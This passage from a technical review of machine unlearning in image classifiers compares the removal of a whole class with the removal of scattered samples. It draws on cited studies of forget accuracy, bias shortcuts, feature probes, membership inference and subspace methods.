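This is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. Without it, accuracy on the aquarium fish returns to 18.9%.

That return counts as a failure only because Cheng and colleagues aim for zero accuracy. A model retrained without aquarium fish still labels 38.4% of them as fish, because it has learned from sharks, rays and other kinds. For a privacy request, that 38.4% would be the target. A forget accuracy of 18.9% would be closer to it than zero is, and fine-tuning's 76.7% would miss it by about as much as zero would.

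The damage to neighbours also depends on the network. When Cheng and colleagues used a vision transformer, SCRUB lowered accuracy on aquarium fish to 1.9% and kept accuracy on the other fish at 99.98%. The removal request was the same in the ResNet-18 experiment, so the overlap between kinds of fish did not make the 41-point loss there unavoidable.

Wang and colleagues compared their method, MeGU, with retraining on the same 20 broad classes. The retrained model's forget accuracy, which unlearning should match, varied widely between subclasses. The table gives forget accuracy for three subclasses with a ResNet-18.

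| | Fox | Beetle | Skyscraper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.4% | 82.6% | 90.4% |
| Retrained model | 6.1% | 67.7% | 67.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 17.7% | 72.1% | 61.0% |
| Amnesiac | 4.3% | 41.0% | 5.1% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| MeGU | 13.1% | 70.4% | 69.1% |

A model can apparently learn enough from other insects to place most beetles in the right broad class, but it does not learn enough from the animals grouped with foxes to do the same for foxes. Amnesiac comes within two points of the target for foxes but misses it by 62 points for skyscrapers. SSD erases all three subclasses almost completely, which is close to the target for foxes but far from it for beetles and skyscrapers. MeGU ends within three points of retraining for beetles and skyscrapers but seven points too high for foxes.

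Wang and colleagues report only average accuracy on the retained images. When SSD removes beetles, its average is 2.3 points below the retrained model's. The other insects make up only 4% of the retain set, so misclassifying all of them would lower the average by about 3.3 points. The 2.3-point gap could therefore mean that SSD misclassifies most of the other insects.

### Concentrated and dispersed damage

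Removing part of a class does not appear to be much easier than removing samples scattered across classes. When half of a class was removed by fine-tuning in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, forget accuracy was an average of 12.6 points too high across the five randomly chosen classes. For 500 scattered CIFAR-100 images, He and colleagues found it was 11.0 points too high. The comparison is rough because the networks and training settings differ.

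The clearer difference is in which retained images are harmed, and the linear model of gradient ascent gives an idea of its size. Suppose a developer removes 250 images with a few ascent steps, images overlap only with others in their own class, and all overlaps within a class are equal. If the model's errors on the removed images are independent, the extra loss on a retained image is proportional to the number of images removed from its class.

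| 250 images removed | Retained images affected | Removed relatives per affected image | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the couches | 250 | 250 | 62,500 |
| Scattered over 100 classes | 49,750 | About 2.5 | About 124,000 |

Scattered removal adds about twice as much total loss as removing part of one class, because each removed image has about twice as many images of its class left in the retain set. But the expected loss per affected image is a hundredth as large, which corresponds to a typical change in prediction a tenth as large. Scattered removal can therefore cause fewer misclassifications despite the higher total loss, since a classifier makes a new mistake only when the change is large enough to move an image across a class boundary. In a real network, images of one class also tend to push the parameters in similar directions, which should concentrate the damage further.

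This agrees with the main side-by-side benchmark, where removing 1,000 scattered images generally preserved more accuracy than removing 1,000 airplanes. It also makes average accuracy an uneven measure of the two requests, because a one-point loss in every class lowers the average by a full point, far more than the 33-point loss on the remaining couches does. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of images in both ways and measure accuracy on the retained images nearest to each removed image. None of these experiments does this.

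Removing part of one class concentrates the damage, which at least makes it easier to find and repair. A developer who removes half the couch images knows to check the remaining ones, and one local teacher can supply better labels for all the removed images. Dolgova and Stich warn that a more varied forget set may need several teachers, each trained on its own neighbourhood, because the average features of a mixed set may not describe any part of it well, but they have not tested this. In their experiment, choosing the neighbours and training one teacher added roughly 70 seconds to fine-tuning time. If training the teacher took most of that time, training one for each of CIFAR-100's classes in turn would take longer than retraining the whole model.

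## What remains inside the model after each kind of removal

Most methods can bring forget accuracy on a whole class to zero, which is the correct value. This does not show that a whole class is easier to remove, because the test may only be easier to pass. Forget accuracy depends only on the label the model outputs, and a change to the last layer can stop the model from outputting a class's label while all the earlier layers still distinguish that class from the others.

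### A class can disappear by changing one number

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class $k$ from the features $\phi(x)$ of an image:

$$z_k(x) = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k.$$

The weights $w_k$ determine how an image's features affect the score for class $k$, while the bias $b_k$ is the same for every image. Zheng, Chen and colleagues subtracted a constant from the bias of one class in a trained ResNet-18 and changed nothing else (*Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, 2026).

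| Dataset | Constant subtracted | Accuracy on the removed class | Accuracy on the other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 93.2% → 0% | 95.5% → 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25 | 76.0% → 0% | 76.5% → 76.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10 | 52.0% → 0% | 65.2% → 65.3% |

Accuracy on the other classes rises slightly because the model no longer mistakes their images for the removed class. The usual measures would rate this as nearly perfect unlearning, but the model's features are unchanged, and adding the constant back restores the class. Zheng and colleagues use this example to warn that the measures can mislead, and do not propose it as an unlearning method.

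Ordinary unlearning can gradually produce the same shortcut. Zheng and colleagues use the bias gradients described earlier to show that once a class has no images left, every training step lowers its bias. Anyone who can read the parameters may then be able to tell which class the developer removed. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose two methods that keep the removed class's bias closer to the others, and three measures of how much it differs from them. However, their analysis predicts that retraining from scratch also lowers this bias. A low bias therefore does not prove that a model used a shortcut, and raising it could move the model further from the retrained one.

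Scattered removal has no such shortcut. Lowering the automobile bias would affect the 4,500 retained automobiles as much as the 500 forgotten ones.

### Putting a new last layer on the old features

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues had already exposed the problem in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, first posted in May 2024 and published by the AI conference AAAI in 2026. They froze every layer of a ResNet-18 except the last, then trained that layer to copy the original model's predictions on CIFAR-10 with the probability of one class set to zero. This took 6.2 seconds, and the result was closer to the retrained model on a membership attack than any of the five established methods they compared it with.

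They then tested what the features of unlearned models could still do by replacing each model's last layer and training only the new layer, on a random 2% of the full training data. The new layer recognised at most 41% of test images from the removed class when it used the retrained model's features, but more than 82% when it used the features left by BadTeacher, SalUn or random relabelling.

To put a number on this residue, Jeon and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $Z_\ell$ be the features at layer $\ell$, and let $Y$ be 1 for images of the removed class and 0 for all others. They estimate the mutual information $I(Z_\ell; Y)$ by training a small network on the frozen features, then calculate

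$$\text{IDI} = \frac{\sum_\ell \left[I(Z_\ell^{\text{unlearned}};Y) - I(Z_\ell^{\text{retrained}};Y)\right]}{\sum_\ell \left[I(Z_\ell^{\text{original}};Y) - I(Z_\ell^{\text{retrained}};Y)\right]}.$$

This information difference index is 1 if the features reveal as much as the original model's and 0 if they reveal only as much as the retrained model's. A negative value means they reveal even less.

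The definition does not work for scattered removal, where the forget set has no class of its own, so in that case Jeon and colleagues replace $Y$ with the correct class label and use only the forget images. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images removed in each case. Their "gradient ascent" also trains on the retain set, so it appears in the table as descent-ascent.

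| Method | Index, whole class | Index, scattered |
|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | −0.06 | 0.32 |
| Descent-ascent | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.67 | −0.07 |
| Random relabelling | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| SalUn | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| BadTeacher | 1.01 | 0.94 |

All six methods reduce accuracy on the removed class to 0.1% or less, yet the resulting models' features range from matching those of the retrained model to matching those of the original. SCRUB's success also depends on the dataset and model. Its index is 0.34 on CIFAR-100 and 0.91 with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10.

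Whole-class removal can still change the model's internal features. Jeon and colleagues' own method, COLA, trains only on retained images. It first pulls the features of each retained class into a tight cluster, which forces the forgotten images into the clusters of other classes, and then trains the whole network as usual. For single-class removal, COLA's index stays within 0.07 of zero on every dataset and network they tested, and on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 the method takes about 3% as long as retraining.

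Scattered removal required a change to COLA, because the clusters that the forgotten images move into can then include those of their own classes. The new version gives each forgotten image the label to which the original model assigns the second-highest probability.

The same index value represents different amounts of information in the two columns. An index of 0.9 means 90% of the difference between the original and retrained models, and that difference is probably small for scattered images, since the retrained model still classifies 96% of them correctly. Jeon and colleagues warn that a low index can also be a sign of general damage to the model. Fine-tuning has an index near zero for scattered removal, but its test accuracy is 92.9%, compared with 95.3% for the retrained model.

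### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simpler test of what features contain. The researcher freezes the network, computes its features for a set of labelled images, and trains a linear classifier to predict a property from them. If the probe succeeds on a removed class, the features still distinguish that class, regardless of what the model's own last layer outputs.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, tested whether probes could distinguish forgotten samples from retained ones in vertical federated learning, where several parties hold different parts of each sample. Guessing scores about 50% on this task. In their experiments, two parties each compute features from half of the input, and a third holds the labels and the final classifier. The features pass between organisations, so a partner could run such a probe in practice.

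After whole-class removal, probes recovered the class with about 99% accuracy on MNIST and more than 96% on COVID-19, a collection of chest X-rays. Comparing these figures with those for retrained models, which ranged from 54% to 83% across six datasets, overstates how much more of the class unlearned models retain. The six datasets exclude MNIST, where the probe scores 99.4% on the retrained model too. The COVID-19 scores above 96% come from fine-tuning and SSD, which left forget accuracy above 90%, so these models still usually named the class.

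Boundary Unlearning, a method that shifts the boundaries between classes, gives clearer evidence because it reduces forget accuracy to zero.

| Dataset | Probe after Boundary Unlearning | Probe after retraining | Retain accuracy (retrained model's in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 94.7% | 79.2% | 77.9% (92.8%) |
| Brain tumour scans | 88.1% | 79.8% | 72.4% (99.1%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | 82.8% | 47.4% (89.7%) |

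The X-ray model never predicts the removed class, but its features still distinguish that class much better than a retrained model's do. Training for longer does not solve this. After 20 passes, the probe still scored about 16 points above the retrained baseline on COVID-19. On CIFAR-10 the gap shrank to 0.6 points, but accuracy on the retained data fell to 21.8%.

The CIFAR-10 excess also depends on the type of probe. When Yu and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, Boundary Unlearning's excess over retraining fell from 4.8 points to 0.4. The retrained model's features apparently contain almost as much information about the missing class as Boundary Unlearning's do, but a linear classifier cannot fully use it. On COVID-19, the excess was still about 12 points.

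Whole-class removal does not always leave residual knowledge. UNSIR, which damages the model with artificial noise and then repairs it on retained data, reduced forget accuracy on COVID-19 to zero and the probe's accuracy to 77.2%, slightly below the retrained model's. However, retain accuracy fell to 70.9%.

### What a probe at chance level can show

Yu and colleagues also removed 5% or 10% of the samples at random. Across seven datasets, the probe's accuracy was between 44.6% and 54.2% for every method, including retraining. The probe would probably give the same result if no unlearning had taken place, so its accuracy here doesn't establish that scattered removal leaves nothing behind.

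In the original model, a random forget set does not differ systematically from the retain set, so a probe should score about 50% before any removal, although Yu and colleagues do not run this test on the original model. After retraining, the sets do differ, because the model has trained only on the retained samples, but the probe still scores about 50%. Its score therefore cannot distinguish complete removal from no removal.

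A chance-level probe score rules out a single direction in feature space that marks the forgotten samples as a group. An unlearning method that pushed them all towards one region would leave such a direction. But the score gives little information about individual memorised images, each of which may affect the features in its own way. Yu and colleagues conclude that linear probes are not enough to check sample removal and suggest membership inference instead.

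### Membership inference needs a different comparison for each request

Di, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, build the attack into the unlearning process. An auditor trains a classifier to tell the model's outputs on forget images from its outputs on test images, and the unlearning method adjusts the model to make this classifier fail. They consider unlearning effective when the auditor cannot tell the two groups apart.

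This is the right goal for scattered removal, because a retrained model treats a random forget set like test data. For a whole class, it can reject a perfect result. Suppose that a retrained CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 94% of test images from the nine retained classes and none from the removed class. An auditor who labels every misclassified image as forgotten identifies all the forget images. If the test set covers all ten classes, $0.9 \times 94\% = 84.6\%$ of its images are classified correctly, so the auditor's accuracy on equal numbers of both kinds is

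$$\frac{100\% + 84.6\%}{2} \approx 92\%.$$

The auditor has detected that the class is missing, not any trace of the removed images. If the test images all came from that class, the same rule would return to 50%, because the model misclassifies those images too.

Jeon and colleagues use another common design, in which an attack is trained to distinguish retained images from test images and then applied to the forget set. On the retrained model, it labels 10.6% of a removed CIFAR-10 class as training data, compared with 75.1% of a scattered forget set. The retrained model saw neither group in training, so the 75.1% is roughly the attack's error rate on unseen images, not a sign of remaining influence. *MUBox*'s membership scores should also be compared with those of a retrained model.

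A lower attack rate doesn't always mean better removal of a whole class, either. After random relabelling or SalUn, the attack labels almost none of the removed class as training data, compared with 10.6% for the retrained model, but the features still contain most of the original information about the class.

The doctoral thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) applies a stronger attack to scattered removal. For 10% of CIFAR-10, the attack's AUC for telling forget images from test images is 50.0% after retraining, the same as guessing. The AUC is only 64.2% even for images that a model did train on, so success and failure are about 14 points apart. SalUn scores 50.9%, fine-tuning 52.1% and gradient ascent 61.0%. Methods that train on the retained data can therefore come close to the retrained model's score on average. Without the retained data, SalUn's score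 rises to 61.1%.

### The label that replaces the missing one

For whole-class removal, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny examines how a retrained model labels images of the removed class. A model retrained without automobiles tends to call them trucks. Khalil and colleagues found the reverse when they removed trucks. Many unlearning methods suppress the old label without reproducing this tendency, and his attack uses the difference to detect them.

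The attack works with one retained class at a time. For trucks, it trains a simple classifier on the model's truck scores to distinguish test images of trucks from those of the other retained classes. It then applies the classifier to test images of automobiles, the removed class, and records the share it classifies as trucks. The retained class with the highest share in retrained models is the nearest neighbour of the removed class.

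| Model | Automobiles that pass as trucks | Beavers that pass as shrews |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 89.6% | 75.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 75.7% | 54.0% |
| Random relabelling | 34.3% | 8.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 18.1% | 13.5% |
| SCRUB | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| SalUn | 5.2% | 4.0% |

Relabelling probably scores badly because it spreads automobiles across all the other classes instead of classifying them mainly as trucks. The test detects this mismatch with retraining, which a forget accuracy of zero does not show. However, it is an unusual membership attack because it uses only test images, so it cannot show whether a particular photograph was in the training data. It also needs retrained models to identify the nearest class and the correct share.

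SCRUB shows why no single test is enough. In Jeon and colleagues' experiment, its features contained about as much information about a removed CIFAR-10 class as the retrained model's features did, but its outputs here are far from the retrained model's pattern. The two studies used different training settings, so tuning may explain part of the difference.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's own method trains the model towards an estimate of the retrained prediction. It sets the probability of the removed class to zero and redistributes the rest according to

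$$q(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta s_y},$$

where $p$ is the original prediction, $s_y$ is the similarity between class $y$ and the removed class, and $\beta = 10$. The similarity comes from the weights of the last layer. With this method, 82.1% of automobiles pass as trucks.

A model that matches the nearest class can still be told apart from a retrained one. In another test, an attacker learns to distinguish the predictions of unlearned models from those of retrained models, and ideally it would do no better than guessing, at 50%. The attacker is right 71.1% of the time for this method, 71.9% for SCRUB and 97.5% for SalUn. Each side of the comparison has only three reference models, so small differences mean little. SalUn's result still stands out because SalUn came within a point of the target in the attack on scattered images. The two attacks compare different things, but SalUn's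 model is easy to tell from a retrained one after the request that looks easier by forget accuracy.

### Where the forgotten features lie after retraining

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, compare the features of original and retrained models directly. They use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They keep the main directions of the retained images' features as the columns of a matrix $U$, then measure how much of any feature vector $z$ those directions miss:

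$$e(z) = \lVert UU^{\top}z - z \rVert.$$

Here $z$ is measured from the average. In the original model, this reconstruction error is similar for forgotten and retained images. After retraining without a whole class, the two errors differ clearly, because the directions that describe the retained images describe the missing class poorly. The features of the missing class also collapse into fewer directions. Fang and colleagues explain that the retrained network was never trained to represent what distinguishes that class.

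The reported separation between forgotten and retained images is much weaker when the removed samples are scattered across many classes, because the two groups share classes and content. Separation here means a difference in reconstruction error, not whether a linear probe can tell the groups apart. Retraining without a class can therefore increase this separation while making that class harder for a probe to recognise.

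Their method, LOFT, inserts a projection between the features and the last layer. It chooses the projection to keep as much variation as possible among retained images and as little as possible among forgotten ones. If $a_r$ and $a_f$ are the shares of variation that it keeps in the two groups, LOFT minimises

$$J = a_f^2 + (1-a_r)^2.$$

If the retain and forget sets varied along entirely different directions, the projection could keep all of the retain set's variation and none of the forget set's, giving $J = 0$. A large random forget set has nearly the same pattern of variation as the retain set, so $a_f \approx a_r = a$. Then $J \approx a^2 + (1-a)^2$, which reaches its minimum of $0.5$ at $a = 0.5$, where the projection discards half of the variation in both sets. Real samples differ slightly from this ideal case, and Fang and colleagues report that learning a subspace can still help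 when removing samples from many classes. LOFT leaves the original parameters unchanged, so anyone with access to the model could take out the projection and recover the removed information.

The subspace analysis supports the overlap explanation because it concerns the retrained model, which no unlearning method or choice of settings has affected. Even in that model, scattered forget images remain mixed with retained ones, in line with the high entanglement score expected for a random set, so a method has no separate region of feature space to erase. A whole class does separate after retraining, but methods can reach zero forget accuracy without producing that separation. The analysis cannot show how much of the contrast comes from overlap alone, since removing a whole class also removes its label from the training data.
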